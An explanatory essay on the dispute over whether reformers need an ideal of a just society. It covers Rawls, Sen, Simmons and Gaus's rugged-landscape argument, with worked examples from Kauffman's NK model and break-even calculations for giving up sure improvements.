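# Rugged landscapes of justice: local optima and the pursuit of an ideal society

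## What is the dispute over ideal societies and gradual reform?

Political philosophers disagree about whether people who want to make their society more just need a picture of a perfectly just society to guide them. Followers of John Rawls, the American author of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), hold that reform without such a picture lacks direction. Their critics, most prominently the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, reply that reformers can recognise and remove injustices without one. Since the 2000s both sides have argued largely through the image of a traveller in a mountain range where height stands for justice. Gerald Gaus turned that image into a formal model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), and much of the later debate concerns what follows if the range has many peaks.

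### Rawls's two kinds of theory

Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory describes a fully just society and the principles that would govern its main institutions. According to Laura Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), it assumes that everyone does what justice demands of them ("full compliance") and that society is economically and socially developed enough to realise justice. Nonideal theory addresses what to do when one or both assumptions fail, because people act unjustly or because poverty and history have put full justice out of reach. Rawls spent only a few pages on how to act when others do not comply.

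Rawls's own ideal is a short list of principles. Every citizen has an equal claim to the widest set of basic liberties that all can enjoy together. Citizens must have fair and equal opportunity to reach the better social positions, and inequalities of income and wealth are acceptable only if they leave the worst-off as well off as possible. Rawls defended these principles by asking what people would choose if they could not tailor the rules to their own circumstances. The political theorist David Wiens (2014), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, stresses that Rawls also took some facts about the world for granted, such as a moderate scarcity of resources. Other philosophers have different ideals. Robert Nozick's just society forbids physical aggression and accepts any distribution of property, however unequal, that arose through just acquisition and voluntary transfer. It also includes a principle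 for correcting past wrongs.

Rawls began with a society that nobody lives in because he thought ideal theory supplies "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of the more pressing problems of injustice. He accepted that people can see that slavery is wrong without a theory of perfection, and he treated such judgements as fixed points that any acceptable theory had to accommodate. But he thought systematic work should settle the ideal first, then use it to decide what to do in its absence. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described nonideal theory as the study of how a society might work toward its long-term goal, usually in gradual steps. His critics dispute whether the ideal should set the direction of those steps.

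People have since applied the labels to related debates, which Valentini's article separates. One is about compliance, such as how much a rich citizen owes the poor when other rich citizens give nothing. Another is about how far principles of justice should depend on facts about human beings. G. A. Cohen thought they do not depend on such facts at all, while the so-called political realists complain that Rawls ignored too many of them. The mountain image belongs to a third debate, between what Valentini calls end-state and transitional theory, over whether a theory of justice should identify the best possible society or look for improvements without necessarily settling what the best would be.

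### Two mountains and a lesser peak

Sen took the transitional side, first in a 2006 article and then in his book *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argued that a theory of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a society more just.

Amartya Sen argued that an account of the ideal society is unnecessary for judging reforms, because comparing two things does not require knowing the best thing of their kind. A surveyor can establish that Mount McKinley in Alaska is higher than Kilimanjaro in Tanzania by measuring both, without knowing that Everest is higher than either. Similarly, to know whether a reform would make a society more just, someone needs a standard for comparing the society before and after the reform.

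Sen argues against sufficiency on the grounds that a society can fall short in many ways. It may lack liberty, equality, welfare or security, and describing a society that has all of them in full does not settle how to trade one off against another. In an analogy reported by openDemocracy, he says that knowing someone considers the *Mona Lisa* the most perfect picture in the world does not tell us how they would rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh. Sen concluded that philosophers should work on comparative justice, a theory of how to weigh these considerations when choosing among the available options.

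The argument about mountains is logically hard to fault, but it is less clear how much it proves about justice, because height is a single quantity that everyone measures in the same way. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a largely sympathetic discussion, accepts that nobody needs an ideal to identify blatant and curable injustices, but denies that this is true in every case. Comparing two types of welfare state, for instance, is far more complex. Other defenders of Rawls have argued that thinking about perfect justice can reveal considerations that belong in the comparison. Wiens, himself a sceptic about ideals, adds that an ideal that is "neither necessary nor sufficient" may still be useful, just as a travel guide to Argentina may help someone have a good holiday there without being necessary or sufficient for one.

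The reply that most influenced the later debate was *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), by the philosopher A. John Simmons. Simmons accepted that a traveller can compare two mountains without thinking of Everest. But he thought Sen had mistaken the purpose of nonideal theory, which on the Rawlsian view is to find a path to full justice. A traveller who wants to reach the highest summit has to know where it is, because one who simply walks uphill may end up on a lesser peak, where every further step leads down.

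The disagreement is partly about what reform is for. If its purpose is to relieve present injustice, Sen's comparisons may be enough. David Schmidtz rejects Simmons's premise, since he thinks there is no such thing as full justice to aim at and that the point of theorising is to keep out of the low ground. Simmons's reply also depends on the terrain having several peaks, as Wiens (2017) explains in his discussion of Gaus in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*. On a mountain with a single peak, anyone who keeps climbing reaches the top, so Sen is right even if full justice is the goal.

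### Social worlds, local optima and global optima

Someone who accepts only improvements can get trapped on a lesser peak. Suppose a family that lives in a suburban house and owns a car is deciding whether to move to a flat in the city and whether to give up the car. The family scores the four possible arrangements out of ten.

| Home | Car | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban house | Yes | 6 |
| Suburban house | No | 2 |
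| City flat | Yes | 4 |
| City flat | No | 9 |

The family would be stranded in the suburb without a car, and in the city it would pay a lot to park a car it rarely used. It can compare any two rows of the table without asking which row is best, as Sen would expect. But because either change alone makes life worse, the family will never leave the suburb if it makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements.

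The four arrangements form a small *landscape*, a set of options that each have a value (height) and a degree of similarity to the others (distance). Distance here is the number of changes between one arrangement and another. The house with a car is a *local optimum*, an option better than every option close to it. The flat without a car is the *global optimum*, the best option in the landscape. A landscape is *rugged* if it has several local optima and similar options can differ much in value. Small changes to the scores can remove the trap. If the house without a car had scored 7 instead of 2, the family could have given up the car and then moved, gaining at each step.

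In the political version, the options are *social worlds*, Gaus's term for possible societies. A description of a social world covers its institutions, rules and background conditions. Height represents how just a social world is, and distance represents how much two social worlds differ in the features that matter to justice. In Wiens's example, a society that distributes resources through unregulated markets is closer to one that combines markets with redistributive taxation than to one that relies on central planning. The *ideal* is the most just social world, or a description of it, so it is the global optimum in a landscape of justice.

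"Most just" could mean the most just of all conceivable societies or only of those that people could actually bring about. Philosophers disagree about which, and the answer affects what an ideal can do. The comparison with the family is also limited, because the family can look up rents and bus timetables before it moves, but nobody can inspect a society that has never existed. Much of Gaus's case against ideals rests on that difficulty.

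### An ideal as target and as benchmark

Rawls's claim that ideal theory guides nonideal theory can be read in two ways, which *Against Ideal Guidance* calls the target view and the benchmark view. On the target view, an ideal is a long-term goal for reform, even if a society can only approach it. On the benchmark view, an ideal is a standard for judging which of two societies is more just, whether or not anyone tries to reach it.

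For the family, treating the carless flat as a target means planning the move and accepting a bad spell on the way, at a score of 2 or 4, to reach the 9. Treating it as a benchmark means grading the other arrangements by how far they fall short of it. Counting changes is the wrong way to measure that shortfall here, because the present house with its car is two changes away from the flat and still scores higher than both arrangements that are one change away. Economists call this the problem of the second best, in which the best option still available need not resemble the ideal.

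An ideal used as a target has to be reachable by some route and fairly concrete. Three people may all accept Rawls's principles but disagree about which direction to take, because one expects a free market to satisfy those principles best, another a capitalist welfare state, and the third socialism. An ideal used as a benchmark can be more abstract, and it can be unattainable, since a standard that no society will ever meet may still help to rank societies.

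An objection to one use may therefore not affect the other. If nobody can predict how very unfamiliar institutions would work, that weakens the case for an ideal as a target, but it does not show that the ideal's principles are a poor standard of judgement. Sen's point about mountains counts against the need for a benchmark but barely affects Simmons's argument for a target, because a traveller who can compare heights may still need to know where the summit is. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, a survey of the debate, also considers whether an ideal could help us judge which responses to injustice are appropriate, but the argument about landscapes mainly concerns targets and benchmarks.

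### Gaus, Wiens, Muldoon and Barrett

Gaus, who taught philosophy at the University of Arizona, accepted for the sake of argument that reform should aim at full justice. But he claimed that when a society needs an ideal to guide it, it cannot locate that ideal with much confidence. If it pursues one anyway, it may pass up fairly sure improvements for an ideal that is mistaken. He preferred what he called the Open Society, in which people with different conceptions of justice share a public morality and remain free to explore their own.

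Wiens criticises ideals but is also wary of Gaus's way of criticising them. He contends that an ideal fails both as a target and as a benchmark, because it adds no information about what to do in an unjust world. He also objects that the mountain image takes the heights for granted. It directs attention to how a society might reach the ideal, and away from how anyone justifies calling a particular society ideal.

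Ryan Muldoon, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, wrote the introduction to the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*'s 2018 symposium on Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. He agrees with Gaus that a diverse and complex society will have no ideal it can realise. In his own work, he has objected that an ideal is liable to change while a society pursues it.

Jacob Barrett, now at Vanderbilt University, wrote his doctoral dissertation on social ideals and social reform under Gaus's supervision. He denies that ideal theory has any special role in guiding reform, though he thinks it sometimes helps, much as thinking about history or dystopias can. He also faults some critics of ideals for thinking too little about the long run. Barrett proposes that reformers try to make their society better at improving itself, without deciding in advance where the improvements will lead.

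## How can interacting institutions produce several separate peaks of justice?

The family in the suburb got stuck because giving up the car was a bad idea where they lived, though it would have been a good one in the city. Similarly, whether changing one institution is an improvement can depend on the other institutions around it, and Gaus thought that this dependence gives a landscape of justice its separate peaks.

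In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Gaus starts from the idea that people use an ideal both to describe a perfectly just society and to judge whether a reform would bring their own society nearer to it. He then asks what the terrain must be like for people who want full justice to need an ideal to reach it. To answer, he has to explain how to measure height and distance when each point on the terrain is a whole society.

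### Height and distance

Gaus calls a framework for scoring and comparing societies a *perspective*. Someone with a perspective starts with standards of justice, such as liberty and reciprocity, and a view of how much each one matters. She then picks out the features of a society that bear on those standards. One of Gaus's examples, a "bleeding-heart libertarian", favours free markets but also cares how the poor fare in them, so the features she picks out include whether the law permits budget deficits, tax increases and cuts to vital services.

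To judge how just a society is, we have to predict how it would work as well as list its features. Wiens imagines a society in which the state gives everyone the same income, assigns everyone an occupation and enforces the assignments by intimidation and force. Before scoring it, we would have to predict how much force the state would need, whether people would do their jobs willingly, and how well off they would be. We would then apply our standards to the predicted society and give it a justice score, which is its height in the landscape.

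The size of the gap between two scores is meaningful, so a rise from 40 to 60 is twice as large as a rise from 40 to 50. Wiens considers this a strong assumption about how well anyone can measure justice. Gaus also wants the score to measure a society's "inherent justice", which does not depend on how close the society is to the ideal.

We work out the distances between societies from their features. We take three societies at a time and ask whether the first is more like the second or the third. Enough of these judgements put all the societies in an order of similarity, which Gaus converts into a numerical distance. In his reply to the symposium on the book, Gaus warns against calling this measure purely descriptive, because we chose the features for their relevance to justice. But the measure doesn't depend on the justice scores, so two societies with nearly the same institutions can differ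 greatly in how just they are. The more often that happens, the more rugged the landscape is.

### Two conditions on an ideal

In Gaus's account, reformers need an ideal theory only if it meets two conditions. The *Social Realizations Condition* requires the theory to supply the standards, relevant features and predictions of how societies work that people need to rank social worlds by their justice. The *Orientation Condition* requires the theory's overall assessment of a social world to take into account how close that world is to the ideal, measured by similarity of features rather than of justice scores.

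Without the Orientation Condition, a theorist would not need an ideal, since she could compare societies by their scores alone, as Sen recommends. Measuring closeness by those scores would not help, because "closer to the ideal" would then mean "more just". The ideal matters only if a theorist can learn something from a society's position that she cannot learn from its score. For instance, a mediocre society might be one reform away from the best one, while a better society is five reforms away.

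Gaus applies this description to theorists who believe they already have a blueprint for an excellent society and want to assemble its parts, starting from the society they live in. He does not think it fits every theory of justice.

### When one institution's value depends on another

Gaus illustrates the problem with an example adapted from another contributor to the symposium. A society has to organise four things: the supply of public goods, the supply of private goods, the distribution of income and the distribution of jobs. It can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies. With ten things to organise, there would be 59,049.

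Suppose a democratic socialist thinks that in the ideal society people would vote on public goods, incomes and jobs, and the market would supply private goods. At present, a bureaucracy provides public goods and the market does everything else. She gives the present society a score of 50 for justice and the ideal 100. Putting public goods to a vote would make society more like the ideal. But while the market still sets incomes, the rich may gain more control over the vote than they had over the bureaucracy, and the score may fall to 40. The same voting system would work well in the ideal society, where citizens also vote on incomes.

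She might get a better result by letting officials set incomes, which Gaus supposes would raise the score to 60. But she would see this as a step away from the ideal, because it would put an expert elite in charge of the economy. By a simple count of differences, the reform takes society no further from the ideal, since society differs from it in three of the four areas both before and after. Her judgment depends on her own view of which societies are alike, and Gaus grants that someone with another view might see the reform as progress toward the ideal. So the shape of a landscape depends partly on how people judge similarity.

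Gaus cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom as evidence that real institutions depend on one another in this way. The Ostroms found that institutions consist of many rules whose effects vary with the other rules and with the environment, so changing one rule may lead to a very different outcome. This is good evidence of interaction, but interaction alone does not create several peaks. If two reforms each improve a society and improve it even more together, they interact, yet a society can adopt them in either order and gain each time. Several peaks can arise only if a reform helps in some settings and does harm in others.

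### Kauffman's NK model

Gaus used a model from evolutionary biology to show how the number of peaks depends on the amount of interaction. The geneticist Sewall Wright had introduced the image of an adaptive landscape in 1932, and *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) developed it into a theory of step-by-step improvement. In this theory, a genotype's neighbours are all those that differ from it by one mutation, and a walk moves only from a genotype to a fitter neighbour. The walk stops at a local optimum, where no neighbour is fitter.

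Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, then studied a family of landscapes whose ruggedness they could adjust. The model describes a system of N parts. In the simplest version each part is either on or off, so there are 2^N possible systems. The parts may be genes in biology, and in politics they might be institutions that a society either has or lacks.

Each part makes a contribution between 0 and 1 to the value of the system. The contribution depends on the part's own state and on the states of K other parts. K can be anything from 0, where no part affects another, to N − 1, where every part affects every other. The value of the whole system, W, is the average of the contributions:

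W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

A part whose contribution depends on K others has 2^(K+1) possible contributions, one for each combination of states, and the modeller draws each one separately at random. Kauffman and Weinberger use random numbers without supposing that genes work by chance. They suppose that the interactions are too complicated to describe one by one, and that random numbers can reproduce their overall statistical pattern.

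Their smallest example has three parts (N = 3), and each part's contribution depends on the other two (K = 2). With all three parts off, the contributions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.47. Switching on the first part changes the contributions to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and the average rises to 0.83. Switching on the third part as well changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, and the average drops to 0.40. The landscape has two local optima: the system with only the first part on, at 0.83, and the system with all three on, at 0.70. The shortest routes from the lower peak to the higher one pass through a system worth either 0.63 or 0.40.

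K also determines how many contributions a single change affects. On average, switching one part replaces K + 1 of the N contributions with new random numbers. In a system of ten parts, one change replaces one contribution if K is 0, five if K is 4, and all ten if K is 9. Neighbouring systems therefore have less in common as K grows.

### From one peak to thousands

If K is 0, there is exactly one peak. Each part's contribution depends only on its own state, so one of its two states is better whatever states the others are in (leaving aside exact ties). The best system has every part in its better state. Any other system can be improved by switching a part that is in its worse state, so it can't be a local optimum. At a random starting point, about half the N parts are in their worse state, so a climber needs N/2 steps on average to reach the peak. Every improving step makes the system more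 like the best one. The review *Models of Extinction* calls K = 0 landscapes "Fujiyama landscapes", after the smooth cone of Mount Fuji.

If K is N − 1, changing any part gives every contribution a new random value, so a system's total is unrelated to the totals of its neighbours. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, derive the expected number of peaks in a few lines:

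1. A system has N neighbours, one for each part that could change.
2. The system and its neighbours make N + 1 systems with independent values from the same distribution, so each of them is equally likely to have the highest value.
3. The chance that a given system is higher than all its neighbours, and so is a local optimum, is therefore 1/(N + 1).
4. There are 2^N systems, so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1).

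For three parts, the formula gives an average of 8/4, or two, local optima. For ten parts it gives 1,024/11, or about 93, and for twenty parts nearly 50,000. Individual landscapes vary around these averages. According to *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013), at most half the systems can be peaks, or 512 for ten parts, because two neighbours cannot both be peaks. This constraint also makes the number of peaks vary less from one landscape to the next than it would if they were scattered completely at random, according to *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025).

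As a system gains parts, peaks become a smaller share of all possible systems, but their number grows because each added part doubles the number of systems, which more than makes up for the falling share. The share falls because each added part also offers another possible way up. With ten parts, one system in eleven is a local optimum, and with a hundred parts, one in 101 is. The geneticist R. A. Fisher made a similar point about evolution. The falling share is easy to miss in Gaus's version, where a single dimension represents similarity. A society on a line has only two neighbours, so if scores were random, about one society in three would be a peak.

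Between the two extremes, the number of peaks rises steeply with K. Kauffman and Weinberger simulated landscapes with 16 parts, which gives 65,536 possible systems. They generated ten landscapes for each value of K above 0 and explored each one from 10,000 starting points.

| K (parts that affect each contribution, besides the part itself) | Local optima (average for K above 0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (by the argument above) |
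| 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 184 |
| 8 | 1,109 |
| 15 | 4,370 |

For K = 15, the formula predicts about 3,855 local optima. Kauffman and Weinberger found more and could not explain why. Since Durrett and Limic's derivation is sound, the discrepancy presumably comes from the simulation.

Even minimal interaction can produce many peaks if the system has enough parts. Durrett and Limic studied the case where each part's contribution depends on just one other part. Their bounds imply that in large systems each added part increases the expected number of peaks by 14 to 21 per cent. When they simulated landscapes with 96 parts, the number of peaks ranged from 128 to more than 30 million.

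*Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes* (2010) examines a landscape of systems with 20 parts and K = 4, where 679 of 1,048,576 systems are local optima. The best systems are very likely to be peaks, but some peaks are no higher than the average system. A climber who has taken every available improvement may therefore have done no better than someone who picked a system at random.

A little interaction can help climbers, though. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 parts, walks ended at an average height of 0.66 when K was 0, 0.71 when K was 2, and 0.58 with complete interdependence. A little interaction allows some combinations to do better than their parts would separately, and climbers can still find some of these combinations. With a great deal of interaction, climbers get stuck after about five steps instead of nearly fifty.

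The high peaks on a mildly rugged landscape also tend to cluster. Kauffman and Weinberger found that the highest ones lie close together when K is 2, and they compared the pattern to France's Massif Central. In Durrett and Limic's simulation, a landscape of systems with 256 parts and K = 1 had about 70 trillion local optima. Two randomly chosen systems of that size differ in 128 parts on average, but the typical local optimum differed from the best system in only 40 to 75, and none differed in more than 120. Someone who knew the best system would therefore know roughly where to look for other good ones. The high peaks quickly stop clustering as K rises.

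### When reformers need an ideal

Gaus applied these results to social worlds, with institutions as the parts and justice as the value. Kauffman and Weinberger estimated K for antibodies at about 40, from the six to eight mutations an antibody goes through as it matures, but Gaus had no measurement of K for societies. He relied on the general pattern that more interaction means more peaks, and drew a conclusion from it about when an ideal is needed.

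On a smooth landscape with one peak, an ideal is unnecessary, because Sen's comparisons are enough to lead reformers to full justice.

On a maximally rugged landscape, an ideal is practically useless. A society that shares all but one of the ideal's features is no more likely to be just than one that shares none of them, so reformers who make a small mistake about what the ideal contains could end up in any society, however just or unjust. Wiens, reconstructing the argument, concludes that an ideal could guide reform there only if people's judgements of justice were as precise and accurate as possible.

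Reformers need an ideal only on a moderately rugged landscape. On such a landscape, similar societies are close enough in justice for reformers to judge the next step with some confidence, but a series of good steps may still end on a peak below the highest one. Jones (2022), in *Ideal Theory as Faith*, compares this to a medical student who wants to serve the poor as a doctor. Leaving medical school to volunteer full time at a homeless shelter would do more good now, but it would end the student's plan to become a doctor. Only someone with the long-term goal in view can see that drawback.

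Gaus therefore agrees with Simmons about moderately rugged landscapes and with Sen about smooth ones. "Moderately rugged" covers everything between the two extremes, which in a system of ten parts could be any value of K from 1 to 8. So an ideal may well be useful whenever institutions interact but not every institution affects every other. Gaus's case against ideals thus also depends on his claim that reformers cannot locate the ideal with much confidence. They may then face what he calls The Choice, between a fairly sure improvement nearby and a less certain move toward the ideal.

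### Eight possible societies

An invented example, not taken from Gaus, shows how an improvement can make an ideal harder to reach. A society can adopt any combination of three reforms, A, B and C, which gives eight possible societies. It adopts or repeals one reform at a time.

| Reforms in place | Justice score | Single changes that raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | None |
| A | 50 | Repeal A (60) |
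| B | 55 | Repeal B (60) |
| C | 52 | Repeal C (60) |
| A and B | 40 | Repeal B (50), repeal A (55), adopt C (100) |
| A and C | 45 | Repeal C (50), repeal A (52), adopt B (100) |
| B and C | 48 | Repeal C (55), repeal B (52), adopt A (100) |
| A, B and C | 100 | None |

The society with all three reforms is the ideal, and the society with none of them is a second local optimum. Two peaks are not unusual for a landscape of this size, since eight such societies with independent scores would also have two on average.

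The reforms work only as a package. Adopting A lowers the score by 10 if neither of the others is in place, by 15 if only B is, and by 7 if only C is. If both B and C are in place, adopting A raises the score by 52. Reforms B and C follow the same pattern. If each reform changed the score by the same amount regardless of the others, there could be only one peak.

Suppose the society starts with reform A alone, at a score of 50. Adopting B would lower the score to 40, and adopting C would lower it to 45. The only improvement is to repeal A, which raises the score to 60. No further step would raise it. The society is more just than before, but it is now three steps from the ideal instead of two.

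Repealing A also increases the loss the society must accept to reach the ideal. From its starting point, it could have adopted C and then B, going from 50 to 45 and then to 100, a dip of 5. After repealing A, it starts at 60 and has to adopt the reforms one by one. Its best route goes through the society with B and C, at 48, so it must accept a dip of at least 12. Any other route takes it down to 45 or 40.

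Whether repealing A was a mistake depends on the reformers' priorities. If the society repeals A first and then takes the direct route to the ideal, its score never falls below 48, whereas going straight from A to the ideal takes it down to 45 for a time. Reformers who care most about the lowest score along the way might prefer to start with the repeal, even though they would then need four steps instead of two. Those who want to reach 100 quickly would do better to keep A. In either case they must know about the ideal, because comparing neighbouring societies at the start would not reveal that a score of 100 is possible.

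Where a society ends up also depends on where it starts. A society that already has two of the reforms can reach the ideal in a single step, and would do so if it always took the largest improvement. A society with only one will go back to having none. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* describes a similar effect in organisations, using the same kind of model. When there are several peaks, an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting influence on its later form because it affects which peak the organisation reaches.

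All this assumes that the society can make only one change at a time. Kauffman and Levin stress that the definition of a single step determines which options are neighbours, and therefore which are local optima. If the legislature could change two reforms in one act, the society with A alone could adopt B and C together and move from 50 to 100. The society with no reforms would still be stuck, because every pair of reforms scores below 60. It could escape without a loss only by adopting all three at once.

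## When should a society give up a sure improvement to move toward the ideal?

The society that had adopted only reform A could repeal it and become more just at once, or it could accept a loss of justice to move toward the ideal. Its reformers could read all eight scores from a table, which real reformers can't do. Gaus's case against ideals concerns reformers who can roughly judge the justice of a few similar societies but have to guess about the rest. These reformers face what Gaus calls The Choice, between a fairly sure local gain and a much less certain ideal.

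### Gaus's argument

Gaus develops the argument over several chapters, which Wiens reconstructs. In outline it runs as follows:

1. The landscape of justice is moderately rugged. (Otherwise reformers either don't need an ideal or can't use one.)
2. People can predict fairly well how a society would work only if it resembles their own. Gaus calls these similar societies the *neighbourhood*.
3. The ideal usually lies outside the neighbourhood.
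4. So people who let an ideal guide their reforms will often face The Choice.
5. Anyone who asks a society to give up a fairly sure gain for an uncertain one must show that the gamble is worth taking.
6. Since nobody can say with much confidence where the ideal is or how to reach it, the case for giving up the sure gain is usually weak.

In his reply to the symposium, Gaus says that critics may dispute his assumptions or whether they apply to politics, but that The Choice follows almost inevitably from those assumptions. How often The Choice arises, and how weak the case for the ideal is when it does, depend on details that the outline does not specify.

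### How often the conflict arises

Gaus thinks The Choice becomes practically certain as a society's institutions multiply and interact more. This is plausible for a landscape as a whole, but it does not follow that every society in it faces The Choice. In the eight-society example, only the three societies with a single reform have to choose between their next improvement and the ideal. For the three with two reforms, the best next improvement is the ideal, and the society with no reforms has no sure gain to give up. People who know that their landscape is rugged still have to find out which of these positions their society is in.

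In *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, a contribution to the symposium, Neufeld and Watson require that an ideal's institutions all be able to coexist, which might seem to make the ideal safer. Gaus accepts this requirement but thinks it is too weak, because institutions that can coexist may still interact in ways that make a society less just.

Gaus's main illustration is the democratic socialist's choice between a vote on public goods and official control of incomes. He gives each society four letters, one each for how it organises public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. M stands for the market, B for a bureaucracy and D for a democratic vote.

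| Society | Justice score | Areas that differ from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| BMMM (the present society) | 50 | 3 |
| DMMM (a vote on public goods) | 40 | 2 |
| BMBM (officials set incomes) | 60 | 3 |
| DMBM (both changes) | Uncertain | 2 |
| DMDD (the ideal) | 100 | 0 |

The socialist orders the societies by similarity as BMBM, BMMM, DMMM, DMBM, DMDD, which does not match the plain count in the last column.

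The table suggests a way around the conflict. In her ordering, the next stop after DMMM is DMBM, which differs from the present society in public goods and incomes. The society can make those two changes in either order. Starting with public goods takes it through DMMM, which scores 40, while starting with incomes takes it through BMBM, which scores 60. Both routes reach DMBM in two steps, so the socialist could take the sure gain first without lengthening the journey.

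This would not work if the officials who set incomes used their new power to prevent a vote on public goods. Gaus does suppose that an expert elite would come to control much of the economy. But then the trouble with BMBM is that it makes later reform harder. That is separate from how closely it resembles the ideal, because a powerful group can block a move even between two very similar societies.

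### The limits of the neighbourhood

Gaus doubts predictions about unfamiliar societies mainly because institutions interact. In one such society, MBDM, the market supplies public goods, a bureaucracy distributes private goods, citizens vote on incomes and the market allocates jobs. Describing these institutions is much easier than predicting what living under them would be like. Social scientists have mostly studied societies where markets supply private goods and largely determine incomes, and their findings may not hold elsewhere.

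Someone who is right about what justice requires can still be wrong about which society would achieve it. Will Wilkinson gives an example from his own past in the Niskanen Center's *How political idealism leads us astray* (2016). He used to believe that a just society would have no state and that private firms would compete to sell protection. This society would have met his standards only if the firms did not join forces and set up a new state, more oppressive than the old one, and he had no good evidence that they wouldn't. He says he kept his belief for years by exaggerating the evidence for it and dismissing the rest.

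Reformers also need to know how to reach the ideal. In *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, Carroll argues that the combined task of identifying the best society and working out how to get there is much harder than defenders of ideal targets suggest.

Some of this uncertainty affects nearby reforms too. Wilkinson himself remarks that modest changes to familiar policies often have consequences nobody predicted or wanted. Gaus can accept this, since his argument requires only that we be more confident about the local gain than about the ideal, though the argument weakens as that difference shrinks.

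Similarity to our own society doesn't fully determine what we can predict, because we know a good deal about some very different societies that already exist. An American can look up how Norway pays for its hospitals, but not how the Norwegian system would work alongside American courts, employers and political parties. Foreign experience therefore extends the neighbourhood, but less than it may appear to, because institutions depend on one another.

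### Evidence from political forecasting

In a later book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), Gaus supports his doubts with the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Barrett also cites. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question asked whether something, such as a country's military spending, would stay about the same, rise or fall. The experts gave a probability for each of the three outcomes, and Tetlock later compared more than 80,000 of these estimates with what happened.

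On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did at least as well. Accuracy also fell the further ahead the experts predicted, and Tetlock reports in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, that it approached chance at three to five years.

*Superforecasting* also describes a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers competed and the best did far better than chance, year after year. But most of the questions had answers within about a year. Gaus accepts that the most talented forecasters sometimes do well five to ten years ahead, but thinks that much beyond this they too do little better than chance. Reforms aimed at an ideal society could easily take longer than that.

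The evidence supports Gaus only indirectly. Tetlock's forecasters predicted what would happen in existing countries, where an election, a war or a financial crisis could upset any forecast, whereas reformers want to know how a society would work if it adopted certain institutions. Someone may be unable to say whether a country will introduce proportional representation in the next twenty years and still be fairly sure that small parties would win more seats if it did. Distance in time also differs from distance in a landscape, since a society could adopt very unfamiliar institutions next year or keep familiar ones for a century.

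Reformers get less feedback than the forecasters did. Tetlock could score a forecast once its date had passed, and the volunteers in the tournament could learn from their mistakes, but nobody can score a prediction about a society that is never built. Tetlock's results therefore give good reason to distrust confident long-range plans, but they do not measure how quickly people's understanding of institutions declines as the institutions become less familiar.

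The limits of political forecasting are also a problem for supporters of local improvement. A pension reform or a new voting system may take decades to have its full effect. If nobody can foresee political events ten years ahead, a society can be sure of the improvement only for the first few years.

### Between the next step and the horizon

In the landscape model, the best society can be close to an existing one, although the ideals philosophers describe are usually remote. If it were one improving step away, reformers could find it by comparing societies slightly different from their own. They could not locate it reliably if it were far outside this neighbourhood. An ideal is most useful as a target when the best society is several steps away, getting there means first making things worse, and people can still predict how it would work.

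In the eight-society example, reformers would be in this position if they could predict the effects of three reforms together. Gaus's argument thus requires the typical dip to extend further than people can predict. He has good reasons to think that they cannot predict far, but he has no measurement of how wide the dips are.

Reformers can see a better society across a dip without knowing which society is best. Suppose they know of one three steps away that scores 85, but don't know whether a more remote one would score 100. They still have to decide whether to give up a sure 60 for a chance of 85. Gaus's doubts about remote societies would not settle that decision, and a theory of perfect justice would help little.

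The philosopher John Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, thinks that such middling goals combine the faults of the other two. In his view, Rawls described a society too perfect to reach from here but not perfect enough to teach people about perfection. A reader replied in the comments that such a goal can encourage people to keep climbing the hill they are on, and that they may see the higher one better from the top. But from the top, every step toward the higher hill leads down, and in the eight-society example, taking the sure gain first makes the dip larger.

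### The break-even chance

Gaus does not say how confident reformers must be before they give up a sure gain, but we can use the eight-society example to calculate it. The society with reform A alone, at 50, can repeal it and be sure of 60, or it can adopt C, drop to 45, and then try to reach 100 by adopting B.

Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and suppose that failure leaves the society stuck at 45. If we ignore losses on the way, the expected score of the attempt is

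100*p* + 45(1 − *p*) = 45 + 55*p*

This is higher than 60 if *p* is greater than 15/55, or about 27 per cent. More generally, the break-even chance is

*p*\* = (S − F) / (I − F)

where S is the score of the sure option, F the score after a failure and I the score of the ideal. In Gaus's example, a socialist who tries for the ideal and gets stuck at 40 gives up a sure 60 for a chance of 100. Her break-even chance is 20/60, or one in three.

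A threshold of 27 per cent is harder to meet than it may look, because three conditions must all hold. Reformers must have identified the right society, it must be as just as they expect, and they must be able to get there. If each condition has a 65 per cent chance of holding, and the chances are independent, the attempt succeeds about 27 per cent of the time and only just meets the threshold. People who feel fairly confident about every part of a plan may therefore have little reason to choose it over the sure improvement.

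The answer changes if the society can reverse a failed step. Suppose it can withdraw reform C, return to 50 and then repeal A. Failure now leaves it at 60, the same score as the sure option, so any chance of success justifies the attempt if temporary losses don't matter.

They usually do matter, so the last column below includes them. It assumes the society spends ten years at 45 before the attempt succeeds or fails, and that reformers care equally about each of the first fifty years.

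| After a failed attempt, the society | Break-even chance, ignoring the temporary loss | Break-even chance, counting the temporary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 45 | 27% | 34% |
| Returns to 50 but can no longer repeal A | 20% | 28% |
| Returns to 50 and repeals A, reaching 60 | Any chance at all | 9% |

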